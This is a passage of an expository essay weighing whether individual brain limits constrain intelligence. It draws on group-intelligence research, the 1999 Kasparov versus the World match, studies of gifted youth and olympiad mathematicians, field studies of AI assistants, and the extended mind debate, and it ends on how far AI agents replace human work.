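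Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence and argued that it didn't support a strong general factor in group performance. Scores on different tasks would also rise and fall together if some groups made little effort on any of them. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three new studies and found that members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while equal turn-taking made no difference.

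In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies with 5,279 people. They again found a general factor, and how well a group collaborated predicted it better than its members' skill did. How much better depends on who takes part, because skill can't explain much when participants are about equally able. Organisation and individual ability may therefore both matter, and neither side of the dispute has shown that good organisation makes members' ability unimportant.

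### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Microsoft arranged a much larger test of whether many people can outthink one. Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated chess player, played White against anyone who wanted to join the other side over the internet, and he beat thousands of people. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky inferred from this result that "Humans often just don't agglomerate very efficiently." He blamed the slowness of speech.

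Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999) gives the rules of the game. Four young champions acted as coaches and recommended moves, players voted for one of these or for a move of their own, and the move with the most votes won. Kasparov moved every other day, and voters then had 18 hours to choose a reply, according to Irina Krush, one of the coaches (Krush and Regan, 1999, in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*).

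Only a small part of the World Team did much analysis. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the number of voters at about 5,000, of whom 90% to 95% saw only the coaches' suggestions. A core of 10 to 20 regulars on the online forum did much of the detailed work. Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* reports that on one turn, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

Krush coordinated the effort. She collected the best ideas from the forum and from grandmasters who wrote to her, and published them as a tree of possible moves, replies and refutations. Contributors could see which lines others had already rejected, so they wasted less work. On move 10 she proposed a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. She had found it on an old pocket chess set and asked another coach to support it. Kasparov called it "a great move". From then until move 50 her recommendation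 won every vote, once by 42.61% to 42.14% against the unanimous advice of the other three coaches.

After move 50 each side had a queen, Kasparov had one pawn and the World Team had two. Computers later showed that the World Team could have drawn from there. Four of its next moves show how it lost:

| Move | Krush's recommendation | Winning vote | What computers later found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | King to the corner | Advance a pawn, 39% to 34% | Both draw |
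| 52 | King to c1 | King to b2, with 42% | Both draw |
| 54 | Give up a pawn | The same | Loses |
| 58 | Queen to f5 | Queen to e4, 49% to 44% | Both lose |

Several of these votes went wrong for organisational reasons. Someone claimed to have cast many false votes on move 51, which Microsoft denied. An analyst then tested the method on move 53 and alone gave about 5% of the vote to a move that gave away the queen. On move 52 one coach was absent, and an influential Russian chess school hadn't updated its website with the latest analysis. On move 58 an email failure meant Krush's recommendation reached the site too late. Angry voters then chose to give away their queen, and Microsoft cancelled the vote. The World Team resigned on 22 October, after 62 moves.

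The losing move, a pawn sacrifice, had a different cause. *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, by Krush, Regan and Hodges, explains that the forum had borrowed it from a similar position in which it worked. The king now stood on a different square, and nobody appreciated how much that mattered. The other three coaches recommended moves that would have drawn, but the World Team followed its best-informed member, whose advice had helped it avoid many bad moves earlier.

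Kasparov also had help in the match. He consulted two grandmasters and a chess program, and he read the World Team's forum during the game. The opposing analysis came mostly from a few dozen of the thousands who took part. Even so, Marko and Haworth report that Kasparov's first analysis after the game missed the winning line.

Nielsen draws the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's, arguing that Krush's coordination made the World Team stronger than any of its members. A chess player who commented on his essay was less impressed, because slow play lets people consult books and move pieces around on a board. The commenter also put Kasparov only about 150 rating points above Alexander Khalifman, one of the grandmasters helping Krush. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 150 points below an opponent can expect to score 30%, counting a draw as half a win, so a close game was not astonishing.

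Later matches have had mixed results for the crowd. Viswanathan Anand beat a team of around 70,000 in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*). The following year, 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in a six-and-a-half-week game (Michigan Public (2025)). The team had five coaches and wrote more than 30,000 forum comments (TarjeiJS, chess.com, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess*). Its members cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, so on average only about one in nine voted on each move. On move five, 35% voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of being played.

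A weaker form of Yudkowsky's inference still holds. Thousands of extra voters added little to what a few dozen strong players had worked out, and they sometimes overruled it. But a single close game can't measure how efficiently minds combine, and a better voting system might have secured a draw.

### The burden of knowledge

If each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, people should start inventing later, cover narrower fields and work in larger teams. The economist Benjamin Jones called this growing amount to learn the burden of knowledge and looked for its effects in US patents. In a 2009 paper, he found that inventors' average age at their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors were also becoming less likely to switch fields between patents, and the average team was growing by about 17% per decade.

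Each of these trends could have other causes. Universities may have lengthened degrees for their own reasons, email has made it easier to work in teams, and expensive equipment requires more people. An ageing workforce would also raise the average age of inventors. Jones tested the last possibility in a study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors. He found that they began to produce major ideas about eight years later at the end of the 20th century than at the beginning, even after allowing for the age of the population.

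The collapse of the Soviet Union provided another test. Soviet mathematicians had worked in partial isolation and were well ahead in some subfields. When their results became widely available, researchers in those subfields suddenly had more to learn. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues found that teams in those subfields then grew faster than teams in subfields where Soviet work had been weaker. Mathematics needs no large laboratories, so equipment can't explain the difference, though emigrating mathematicians may have supplied some of the new co-authors.

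### Why research takes more people than it used to

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much progress a given amount of research produces, in a paper called *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as:

Research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. The number of researchers here is an effective number, calculated as research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

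The burden of knowledge is only one possible reason. Another is that researchers made the easiest discoveries first, which would slow any mind that came later. Yudkowsky accepts that this may be happening in physics but mostly blames bureaucracy.

How steeply research productivity appears to decline also depends on the measure of growth. If a technology improves from 1 to 2 to 3, each step adds the same amount, but growth falls from 100% to 50%. Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that economy-wide productivity grows by roughly constant amounts. If so, dividing percentage growth by the number of researchers exaggerates the decline.

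Newer evidence casts doubt on whether ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues followed US firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. The link between patents and firms' growth was fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patents had declined. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can file more of them for the same amount of invention. Still, the slowdown in growth may have causes outside research.

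The trends Benjamin Jones found are better evidence that individual brains limit collective progress, because they concern how long people take to learn and how much they can cover. But late starts alone can't explain the fall in research productivity. Losing eight years from a 40-year career removes a fifth of it, while measured US research productivity fell by 98%. If the burden of knowledge is the main cause, narrow specialisation and coordination must account for much more of the fall, but nobody has measured how much they reduce productivity.

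Individual brain limits would still matter even if problems had become harder. If a chip now takes 18 times as much research to improve, engineers who thought faster could do the design work with fewer people and fewer meetings. They would still have to wait for factories to make test chips, and Bloom and colleagues' figures for research spending don't separate the cost of that waiting from the cost of the thinking.

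## Whether differences in ability persist when people share the same tools

Two engineers on the same team can use the same software, read the same journals and ask the same colleagues for help. If achievement depended almost entirely on culture and tools, the two should achieve about the same amount, even if one has a much better memory or reasons much faster. Studies that follow people of different ability through similar schools and jobs can partly test this, while historical comparisons can't.

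None of these studies gives everyone exactly the same tools. They also measure ability with tests, usually in childhood or adolescence, and the scores reflect practice and family as well as biology.

### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) began in the United States in the early 1970s and has followed more than 5,000 people into adulthood. It found most of them by giving children of about 12 the SAT, a university entrance test designed for 17-year-olds. Very able children would all score near the maximum on a test for their own age, which would hide the differences between them. On the SAT's mathematics section, which is scored from 200 to 800, a score of 500 by age 13 put a child in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000.

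In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report on more than 2,300 people in the top 1% of ability, divided into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. More than 25 years later, 13.2% of the highest quarter held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the lowest quarter and about 1% of the general population. The highest quarter was also more likely to have a doctorate, scientific publications and a very high income. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold above which more ability stops mattering. They argue that earlier researchers saw one because their tests were too easy, their samples too small or their follow-ups too short.

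*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) examined whether people with higher mathematics scores at age 13 later achieved more simply because they received more education. It grouped 1,586 participants by highest degree. Among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with the score. Lubinski and Benbow add that similar differences remained after allowing for the quality of the university.

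Two people with doctorates from similar universities have had much the same access to libraries, instruments and training, so the later difference between higher and lower scorers is fairly strong evidence against the idea that tools cancel out differences in ability. But if the higher scorer gets a job in a better laboratory after the doctorate, part of that difference comes from the laboratory.

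Ability also leaves a lot unexplained, since nearly 87% of the highest quarter had no patent. Robertson and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, found that interests and lifestyle preferences also matter, and that a person's strengths help predict the field they succeed in. Among 563 participants who also took spatial tests, those who later obtained patents had tended to be stronger in spatial than verbal ability, while those who published in the humanities or social sciences showed the opposite pattern. All the participants had entered a talent search, so the results may not hold for equally able children whose parents or teachers never put them forward.

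### Mathematicians with equal scores and unequal careers

Mathematics is a useful test case because it requires little equipment. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives teenagers from more than 100 countries the same six problems, worth 42 points in total. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the careers of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Their average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

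Among participants from the same country and year, each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Someone who scored 27 instead of 16 was therefore about 11 percentage points more likely to earn the PhD. Of all participants, 22% earned one. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

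Agarwal and Gaule also compared 145 Olympiad gold medallists who earned mathematics PhDs with 9,049 people who earned theirs at ten leading universities. The gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Students at those universities had some of the best teachers and libraries in the world, so this gap is hard to attribute to tools. The exact ratio is unreliable because only about nine of all Olympiad participants, or 0.2%, won a Fields Medal.

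Olympiad scores also reflect how much a teenager has trained. A high score might itself help a career, by raising the student's confidence or getting them into a better university, and Agarwal and Gaule could not test for this directly.

The same data show how much opportunity matters. Participants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than participants from high-income countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule report that those from low-income countries also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations, but these figures are somewhat too high because they are log points read as percentages. The publication gap of 0.337 log points converts to about 29%.

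On the same logarithmic scale, one Olympiad point is worth about 0.026, so the disadvantage of coming from a low-income country is about as large as the effect of scoring 13 points lower:

0.337 ÷ 0.026 ≈ 13 points

That is more than a standard deviation. The study could not establish why the gap exists. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and their graduates may have more reason to choose better-paid work. Some may also have trained harder to reach the same score. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers if participants from low- and middle-income countries had published at the high-income rate. That estimate leaves out everyone who never reached an Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the participants.

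### Who becomes an inventor in Finland

*Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) linked records on 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981 to European patents and found 9,844 inventors. Children of the highest-income parents were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the lowest-income parents. The ratio was much the same as in the United States, even though Finland has low income inequality and free university education.

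Most of this association seems to reflect the parents' education rather than their money. To test whether educated parents cause their children to invent more, Aghion and colleagues used the distance from a parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. Growing up nearby made a parent more likely to earn a master's degree, and the children of parents who earned one because they grew up nearby were considerably more likely to become inventors. The method assumes that distance had no other effect on the children. Towns near universities may also have had better schools and employers, so the researchers controlled for many local conditions and used the opening of new universities.

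A school reform in the 1970s put all children into comprehensive schools instead of sorting them early into separate tracks. After the reform, parents' education had a much weaker effect. The earlier system had evidently held back some able children.

Finland also gives nearly all its male conscripts an intelligence test. In an earlier paper, *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), the same researchers found that men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even when compared with brothers close in age. Brothers usually grow up with the same parents and books and often attend the same schools, so the result is further evidence that ability matters when surroundings are similar. But Agarwal and Gaule describe the link between test scores and inventing as "relatively weak". The 2017 paper also found that a high score increased the chance of becoming an inventor by more among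 sons of high-income fathers, so ability and opportunity seem to reinforce each other.

Even if tools supply most of human capability, they can make a better brain more valuable. Suppose a set of tools multiplies everyone's output by ten, so that one inventor goes from 2 units to 20 and another from 3 to 30. The tools account for 90% of what each produces, but the gap between the two inventors has grown from 1 unit to 10.

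### When everyone gets the same AI assistant

Some tools do a large part of the task instead of multiplying what the user does, and these can narrow gaps, as reminders did in the memory experiments. AI assistants can work either way. Three field studies gave people in real occupations access to one:

| Work | Change for weaker performers | Change for stronger performers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | +34% | almost none |
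| Management consulting | +43% | +17% |
| Small businesses in Kenya | −8% | +15% |

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, but the staggered timing let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. With the assistant, agents solved 14% more problems per hour on average, and most of the gain went to novices and less skilled agents. The researchers think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it.

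Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. On tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4 could do well, consultants who had scored below average on an initial task improved more than those who had scored above average. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without AI, because people who do badly partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time. On another task, chosen because the model handled it poorly, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

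Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave half of 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya access to a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp. Access had no clear average effect on revenue and profit, but it widened the gap between owners, because those whose businesses had already been doing well gained while the others appeared to lose. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

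The results suggest that an assistant narrows gaps when it gives workers a good answer they only have to pass on, and widens them when workers have to judge which answer fits. This pattern comes from comparing three quite different studies, none of which tested it directly and all of which used models from 2023 or earlier. A stronger assistant might give the Kenyan owners advice that needs less judgement, which would make their work more like customer support.

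Narrower gaps in performance are weak evidence that individual ability no longer matters. In the customer-support study, good replies still depended on the skill of the best agents, which the assistant made available to everyone else.

### Chollet's argument from exceptional people

Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion relies partly on what people with very high IQs achieve. He argued that if the brain determined how well someone solves problems, these people would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and gain extraordinary control over the world. He wrote that they do not show "proportionally exceptional levels of personal attainment". He inferred that an AI with a superhuman brain, in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person. He also pointed out that Richard Feynman and James Watson reported IQs of 126 and 124, about the same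 as many scientists who never discover anything important.

Exceptional ability usually leads to a fairly ordinary career. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, followed participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) into middle age. They found that 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organisations. These rates are high for such rare positions, but more than nine in ten participants held none of them.

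The examples of Feynman and Watson are less persuasive, because far more people have IQs in the 120s than above 150. On the usual IQ scale, about 6.8% of people score between 120 and 130 and about 0.04% score above 150, a ratio of roughly 160 to 1. Even if someone in the higher group were 50 times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would still produce more great discoverers.

The word "proportionally" is also unclear. IQ ranks people against one another, so a score of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than 100. Without a scale that measures amounts of intelligence, nobody can say how much achievement would be proportional to it.

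### How far human differences can be extrapolated

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's answer to Chollet, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?", but his main objection was that even these people had ordinary human brains. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. Yudkowsky described humans as "compressed into one tiny little dot" among all possible minds.

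He supported this with a genetic argument. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten separate genes, each present in half the population. Only about one person in 1,000 would inherit all ten (1 in 2<sup>10</sup>), too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complex biological machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and people differ mainly in small variations on the same design. Small variations can still add up, as they do for height, so we can't infer from this exactly how narrow the human range is. But the argument makes it unlikely that any person has had a fundamentally different kind of mind.

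Yudkowsky also gave a counterexample to the rule that no mind can do more than the best humans. No human could have worked out Go alone and then beaten the world's best players. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days, by playing against itself. Go suits this method because its rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. But Yudkowsky argued that anyone who thinks the rule holds for science or engineering, although it fails for Go, has to explain why.

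Human differences can refute the strongest form of the bottleneck claim, on which a better brain would add nothing. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher scores at 13 produced more patents and papers. The differences can't show how much a far larger or faster mind would add, because nobody in the data has one. Suppose a typical brain has a capacity of 1 and the best human brain 1.2. Two invented formulas for output fit the human range almost equally well:

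| Capacity (x) | Output = x | Output = 2 − e<sup>−(x − 1)</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

No one could tell 1.20 from 1.18 using real data on careers, so the careers of gifted people are compatible with both formulas. Chollet's view resembles the second, in which the surroundings soon limit what extra capacity can achieve. Yudkowsky's view is closer to the first, though he expects some loss and guesses that brains a thousand times faster would bring a 50-fold gain.

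## Whether a person and their tools form one cognitive system

Some philosophers argue that external objects can be literal parts of a person's mind, a view called the extended mind thesis. Studies of people with equal tools instead treat the tools as separate from their users. If the thesis is right, testing people without their tools may be like testing them with part of the brain switched off.

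### Otto's notebook and Inga's memory

The best-known defence of the thesis is *The extended mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Clark is listed first because he believed the thesis more strongly, according to a footnote in the paper.

Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris players, who can turn a shape in their imagination or on the screen. They then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. The implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking. The computer does the same work, so they see no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull. They generalise this into what is now called the parity principle, which holds that if something outside the head does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking.

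Clark and Chalmers's main example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had this belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as memory guides hers. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even if nothing in his brain had been different before he read the entry.

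A common reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address itself when he reads it there. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers that Inga could equally be said to believe only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because a belief about where the address is stored explains nothing about what she does. Clark thinks such a belief is just as unnecessary for Otto, because he uses his notebook so habitually.

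Not every notebook qualifies. Clark sets three conditions:

- **Reliable access:** the person nearly always has the tool and typically uses it when it is relevant.
- **Easy access:** the person can get the information without difficulty when they need it.
- **Automatic trust:** the person accepts the information about as readily as a clear memory.

In the original paper, Clark and Chalmers also mentioned that Otto consciously accepted each fact when he wrote it down, but they were less sure that this was necessary, because people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

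### Tools that do what brains cannot

The parity principle works best for tools that do the same job as part of the brain. But much of a notebook's value comes from the fact that its entries, unlike memories, don't fade or change when Otto stops thinking about them. Later supporters of the thesis, such as Richard Menary and John Sutton, therefore argue that a tool can be part of a person's thinking by complementing the brain. *From computers to cultivation* gives the example of multiplying very large numbers with pencil and paper. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes actors who relied on a combination of props, plot diagrams and their positions on stage to remember a huge number of roles, and who would have remembered differently without these aids.

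This version describes written arithmetic better, but it makes the boundary of the mind harder to draw, because almost every useful tool does something a brain can't. One response is to treat integration as a matter of degree. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) describes a scheme by Richard Heersmink that rates tools on several scales, including durability, trust and how closely a tool is fitted to its user.

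### Whether a connection is enough

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of a process because it is causally connected to it. The paper opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, nerve cells make a muscle contract without being part of the muscle.

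Adams and Aizawa think that what happens inside an object decides whether it is part of a mind. They argue that thinking must involve representations whose meaning doesn't depend on social convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" mean something only because people have agreed how to read them, while Inga's brain states have meaning without any such agreement. In an earlier paper, they pointed out that human memory follows regular patterns, such as chunking, that notebooks and photo albums don't share.

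Clark replied to that earlier paper by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words. The words have meaning only by convention, but we would still count the pictures as part of a Martian's memory. He also suspects that processes within the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from those involving a notebook. Adams and Aizawa answered that they had only ever required some part of a thought process to have meaning independent of convention. That concession weakens their case against Otto, because the whole process of looking up an address includes his brain.

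Anyone who relies on connection alone does commit the fallacy. Clark and Chalmers don't, because they also rely on the notebook doing the job of memory. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher also reject the charge, but they accept that supporters need to explain when thinking spreads across a connected system. There is no agreed answer, partly because, as Adams and Aizawa admit, psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

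### Whether the mind only uses its tools

Robert Rupert proposed a more cautious alternative in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). On this view, called embedded cognition, thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings, but they remain outside the mind. For example, if a man wants to speak to his friend and she is the only other person in the room, he can find her by looking for signs of life instead of comparing everything he sees with a detailed mental picture of her.

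Rupert adds that understanding one thing often requires studying another that isn't part of it. Historians have to study Germany's economy in the 1920s to understand its invasion of Poland in 1939, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that if embedded cognition explains the evidence equally well, researchers should prefer it because it changes existing theory less. He warns that treating every combination of person and object as a system could produce a vast number of systems, many lasting only moments.

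Clark's later position partly answers this worry. In a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, he describes thinking as "organism centered even when it is not organism bound", with the brain as the most active part. Otto's notebook and phone would then belong to one system because the same brain uses both. This also brings Clark closer to Rupert, and their views often predict the same behaviour, such as Otto getting lost if he loses his notebook. Experiments on reminders and written notes are therefore unlikely to settle which view is right.

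### Unread books and the internet

Another objection is that the thesis counts too many things as part of the mind. The parity principle fits naturally with functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. In a 2009 paper, *Extended Cognition and Functionalism*, the philosopher Mark Sprevak argued that functionalism doesn't support Clark and Chalmers's conditions. We would still call something in a Martian's head a memory even if the Martian seldom used it or didn't automatically trust it. By parity, a notebook that its owner seldom uses or doesn't automatically trust should count too. Sprevak thought that this reasoning, taken far enough, implied that people have beliefs from books they have never read. He considered that absurd and took it as a reason to doubt functionalism.

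Clark and Chalmers don't accept such extreme cases. They expect the internet to fail several conditions for most people, though some files on a person's own computer might pass. Clark also excludes a book in his home library. These verdicts are sensible, but they don't answer Sprevak, who asks why the conditions should apply to a notebook if they don't apply to a Martian's memory. Requiring people to have accepted the information in the past would exclude unread books, but also beliefs people pick up unconsciously.

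### Search engines and chatbots

Even with the conditions in place, the verdict on current tools depends on how people use them:

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Search engine | Conversational AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable access | Yes | Usually, with a phone | Usually, with a phone |
| Easy access | Yes | Often, if the user knows what to search for | Often, if the user can describe the problem |
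| Automatic trust | Yes | Not for a careful user | Not for a careful user |
| Accepted in the past | Yes | Not for a new page | Not for a new answer |

Clark wrote that using Google on a phone would fail the trust condition. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reach a similar conclusion about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They cite tests in which models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right, so a sensible user checks the answers. They write that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". They prefer to call these models "AI extenders", a term from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold for tools that extend a person's abilities without requiring automatic trust.

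The trust condition concerns the user's habits rather than the tool's accuracy. A student meets it by copying a chatbot's answers without checking them, but not if they check each one. Oddly, this means the careless student would have the more extended mind. As chatbots become more accurate, checking their answers becomes less worthwhile, so more people may meet the condition.

Otto's notebook also differs from a chatbot because it already contains the address when he decides to go to the museum. A chatbot writes its answer when someone asks, and it may write a different one the next time, so it is hard to say which belief the person had before asking. A saved answer that the person has already read and accepted is much more like an entry in the notebook.

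Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, argues that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of biological and other resources. He thinks recognising this should change how people see the threats and promises of AI. But even if people have always thought with tools, AI may not fit the pattern of earlier ones.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that theories of the extended mind don't adequately describe generative AI, because they were designed for tools that stay as their users leave them. They compare generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements. In their main example, someone at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but pauses before saying what is wrong with his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts the word because it expresses what they already thought.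 An AI system could make such suggestions continually while a person writes.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtended cognition", a blend of "intended" and "extended", for cases where a system's contributions become part of a person's intentional creation of something and the person keeps some sense of being its author. The contributions have to be small and mixed into the person's own work, such as a word supplied in the middle of a sentence. Asking a chatbot for an essay doesn't qualify, because the person receives a finished piece, like a reply in a conversation.

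Their account describes shared writing better than the notebook example does, but a sense of authorship is a poor measure of what someone contributed, because a person who accepts every suggestion might still feel like the author. They acknowledge that people may adopt suggestions out of laziness or for fear that their own work would be worse.

### AI systems with notebooks of their own

The same reasoning can apply to machines. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot called Digital Andy to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They put 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, into a searchable database rather than retraining the language model. When a user asks a question, a separate app finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

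When the researchers asked "Who is Otto?", the ordinary model explained the Germanic origins of the name, while the model with the database identified the man with the notebook. The ordinary model could also answer correctly if the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, so it had evidently learned about Otto in training. Smart and colleagues don't think this overlap between the training and the database matters much, since Inga could use a notebook too, even if she also remembered the address.

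A more serious problem is that the app, rather than the model, starts the search. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas Digital Andy receives passages the app has chosen. Smart and colleagues therefore conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they say they disagree among themselves about how much this matters. They add that newer models can start searches and use other software on their own, which removes the problem. Anyone who counts Otto's notebook as part of Otto would then need some other reason not to count an AI system's database as part of the AI.

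*Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges the assumption that a person must be at the centre of an extended system. It introduces "human-extended machine cognition", in which the machine is at the centre and people extend it. For example, a person who answers an AI system's questions might be one of its tools.

### What the dispute changes in a comparison with AI

The dispute affects who gets credit for a result. If a notebook or program is part of a person, what it produces is partly that person's achievement. If it is only a tool, the person deserves credit for using it well, and perhaps its makers deserve some too.

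Whether tools count as part of a person's cognitive system also affects which comparison seems natural. Margondai and colleagues describe a test by Harsha Nori and colleagues in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians could not use search engines or consult colleagues. For a supporter of the extended mind thesis, this may be like testing Otto without his notebook. But someone who rejects the thesis can also object that physicians don't normally work this way. The right comparison depends mainly on what the test is meant to find out. A test without tools can measure what physicians know, but a hospital deciding how to diagnose patients should compare physicians using their usual tools with AI systems using theirs.

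Counting a notebook as part of a person's mind doesn't make information move faster between the notebook and the brain. Clark and Chalmers accept that Otto's link to his notebook is probably much slower than Inga's link to her memory. They argue that he still has beliefs, since a person with unusually slow biological memory would have them too. That is a reasonable point about belief, but speed greatly affects how much someone can do.

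Smart and colleagues imagine Otto using a portable device connected to a database like Digital Andy's. In one setting, a search returns 20 paragraphs, or about 2,300 words at their average length. Otto would need about ten minutes to read them at 238 words a minute, while a language model can usually start answering from that much text within seconds. Otto and the model would have the same external memory, and both might count as extended systems, but Otto would be much slower. Counting the database as part of his mind would not remove this limit, because his reading speed would then limit how quickly one part of his mind can use another. The extended mind thesis therefore does not support the bottleneck claim.

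Counting tools as part of a person's mind could make it seem true by definition that AI has no advantage over humans. If every AI system that people use is part of them, no such system can outperform them, because its results are also theirs. But this would not show whether the human part contributes anything. Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system to prove a theorem and reads the finished proof an hour later. If the system counts as part of her mind, she gets some credit for the proof, even though the system would have found the same proof for anyone else who asked.

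## Whether AI is another tool or replaces the person using it

The more parts of an intellectual job a machine does, the less it resembles a tool. Most such jobs have at least five parts: choosing the problem, breaking it into steps, carrying out the steps, checking the result and deciding what to do next. A mathematician who asks an AI system for a proof and later reads it has done part of the work, whether or not the system counts as part of her mind.

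Suppose a hospital manager wants to know why patients wait longer on Mondays. With a calculator, she chooses which figures to compare, and the calculator does the arithmetic. A search engine finds reports about other hospitals, but she has to read them and judge which ones apply to hers. An AI agent, a system that can use software and repeatedly use its own results to take further steps, needs only her question and access to the appointment records. It can propose several explanations, write code to test each one, drop those that fail and draft a new staff schedule.

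| Step | Calculator | Search engine | AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Person | Person | Usually the person |
| Breaking it into steps | Person | Person | Agent |
| Carrying out the steps | Machine does the arithmetic | Machine finds pages and the person reads them | Agent |
| Checking the result | Person | Person | Agent, testing software and sometimes the person |
| Deciding what to do next | Person | Person | Agent during the task, person afterwards |

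A calculator or search engine stops after each operation and waits for the user's next input. An agent can go through hundreds of steps without the user checking any of them. If a job has 200 steps of ten seconds each, an agent working alone finishes in 33 minutes. If the user spends a minute approving each step, the job takes almost four hours, and the approvals take up 86% of that time. The same software can therefore be a tool in one office and replace most of a person's work in another, depending on how closely people supervise it.

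### Models as libraries and markets

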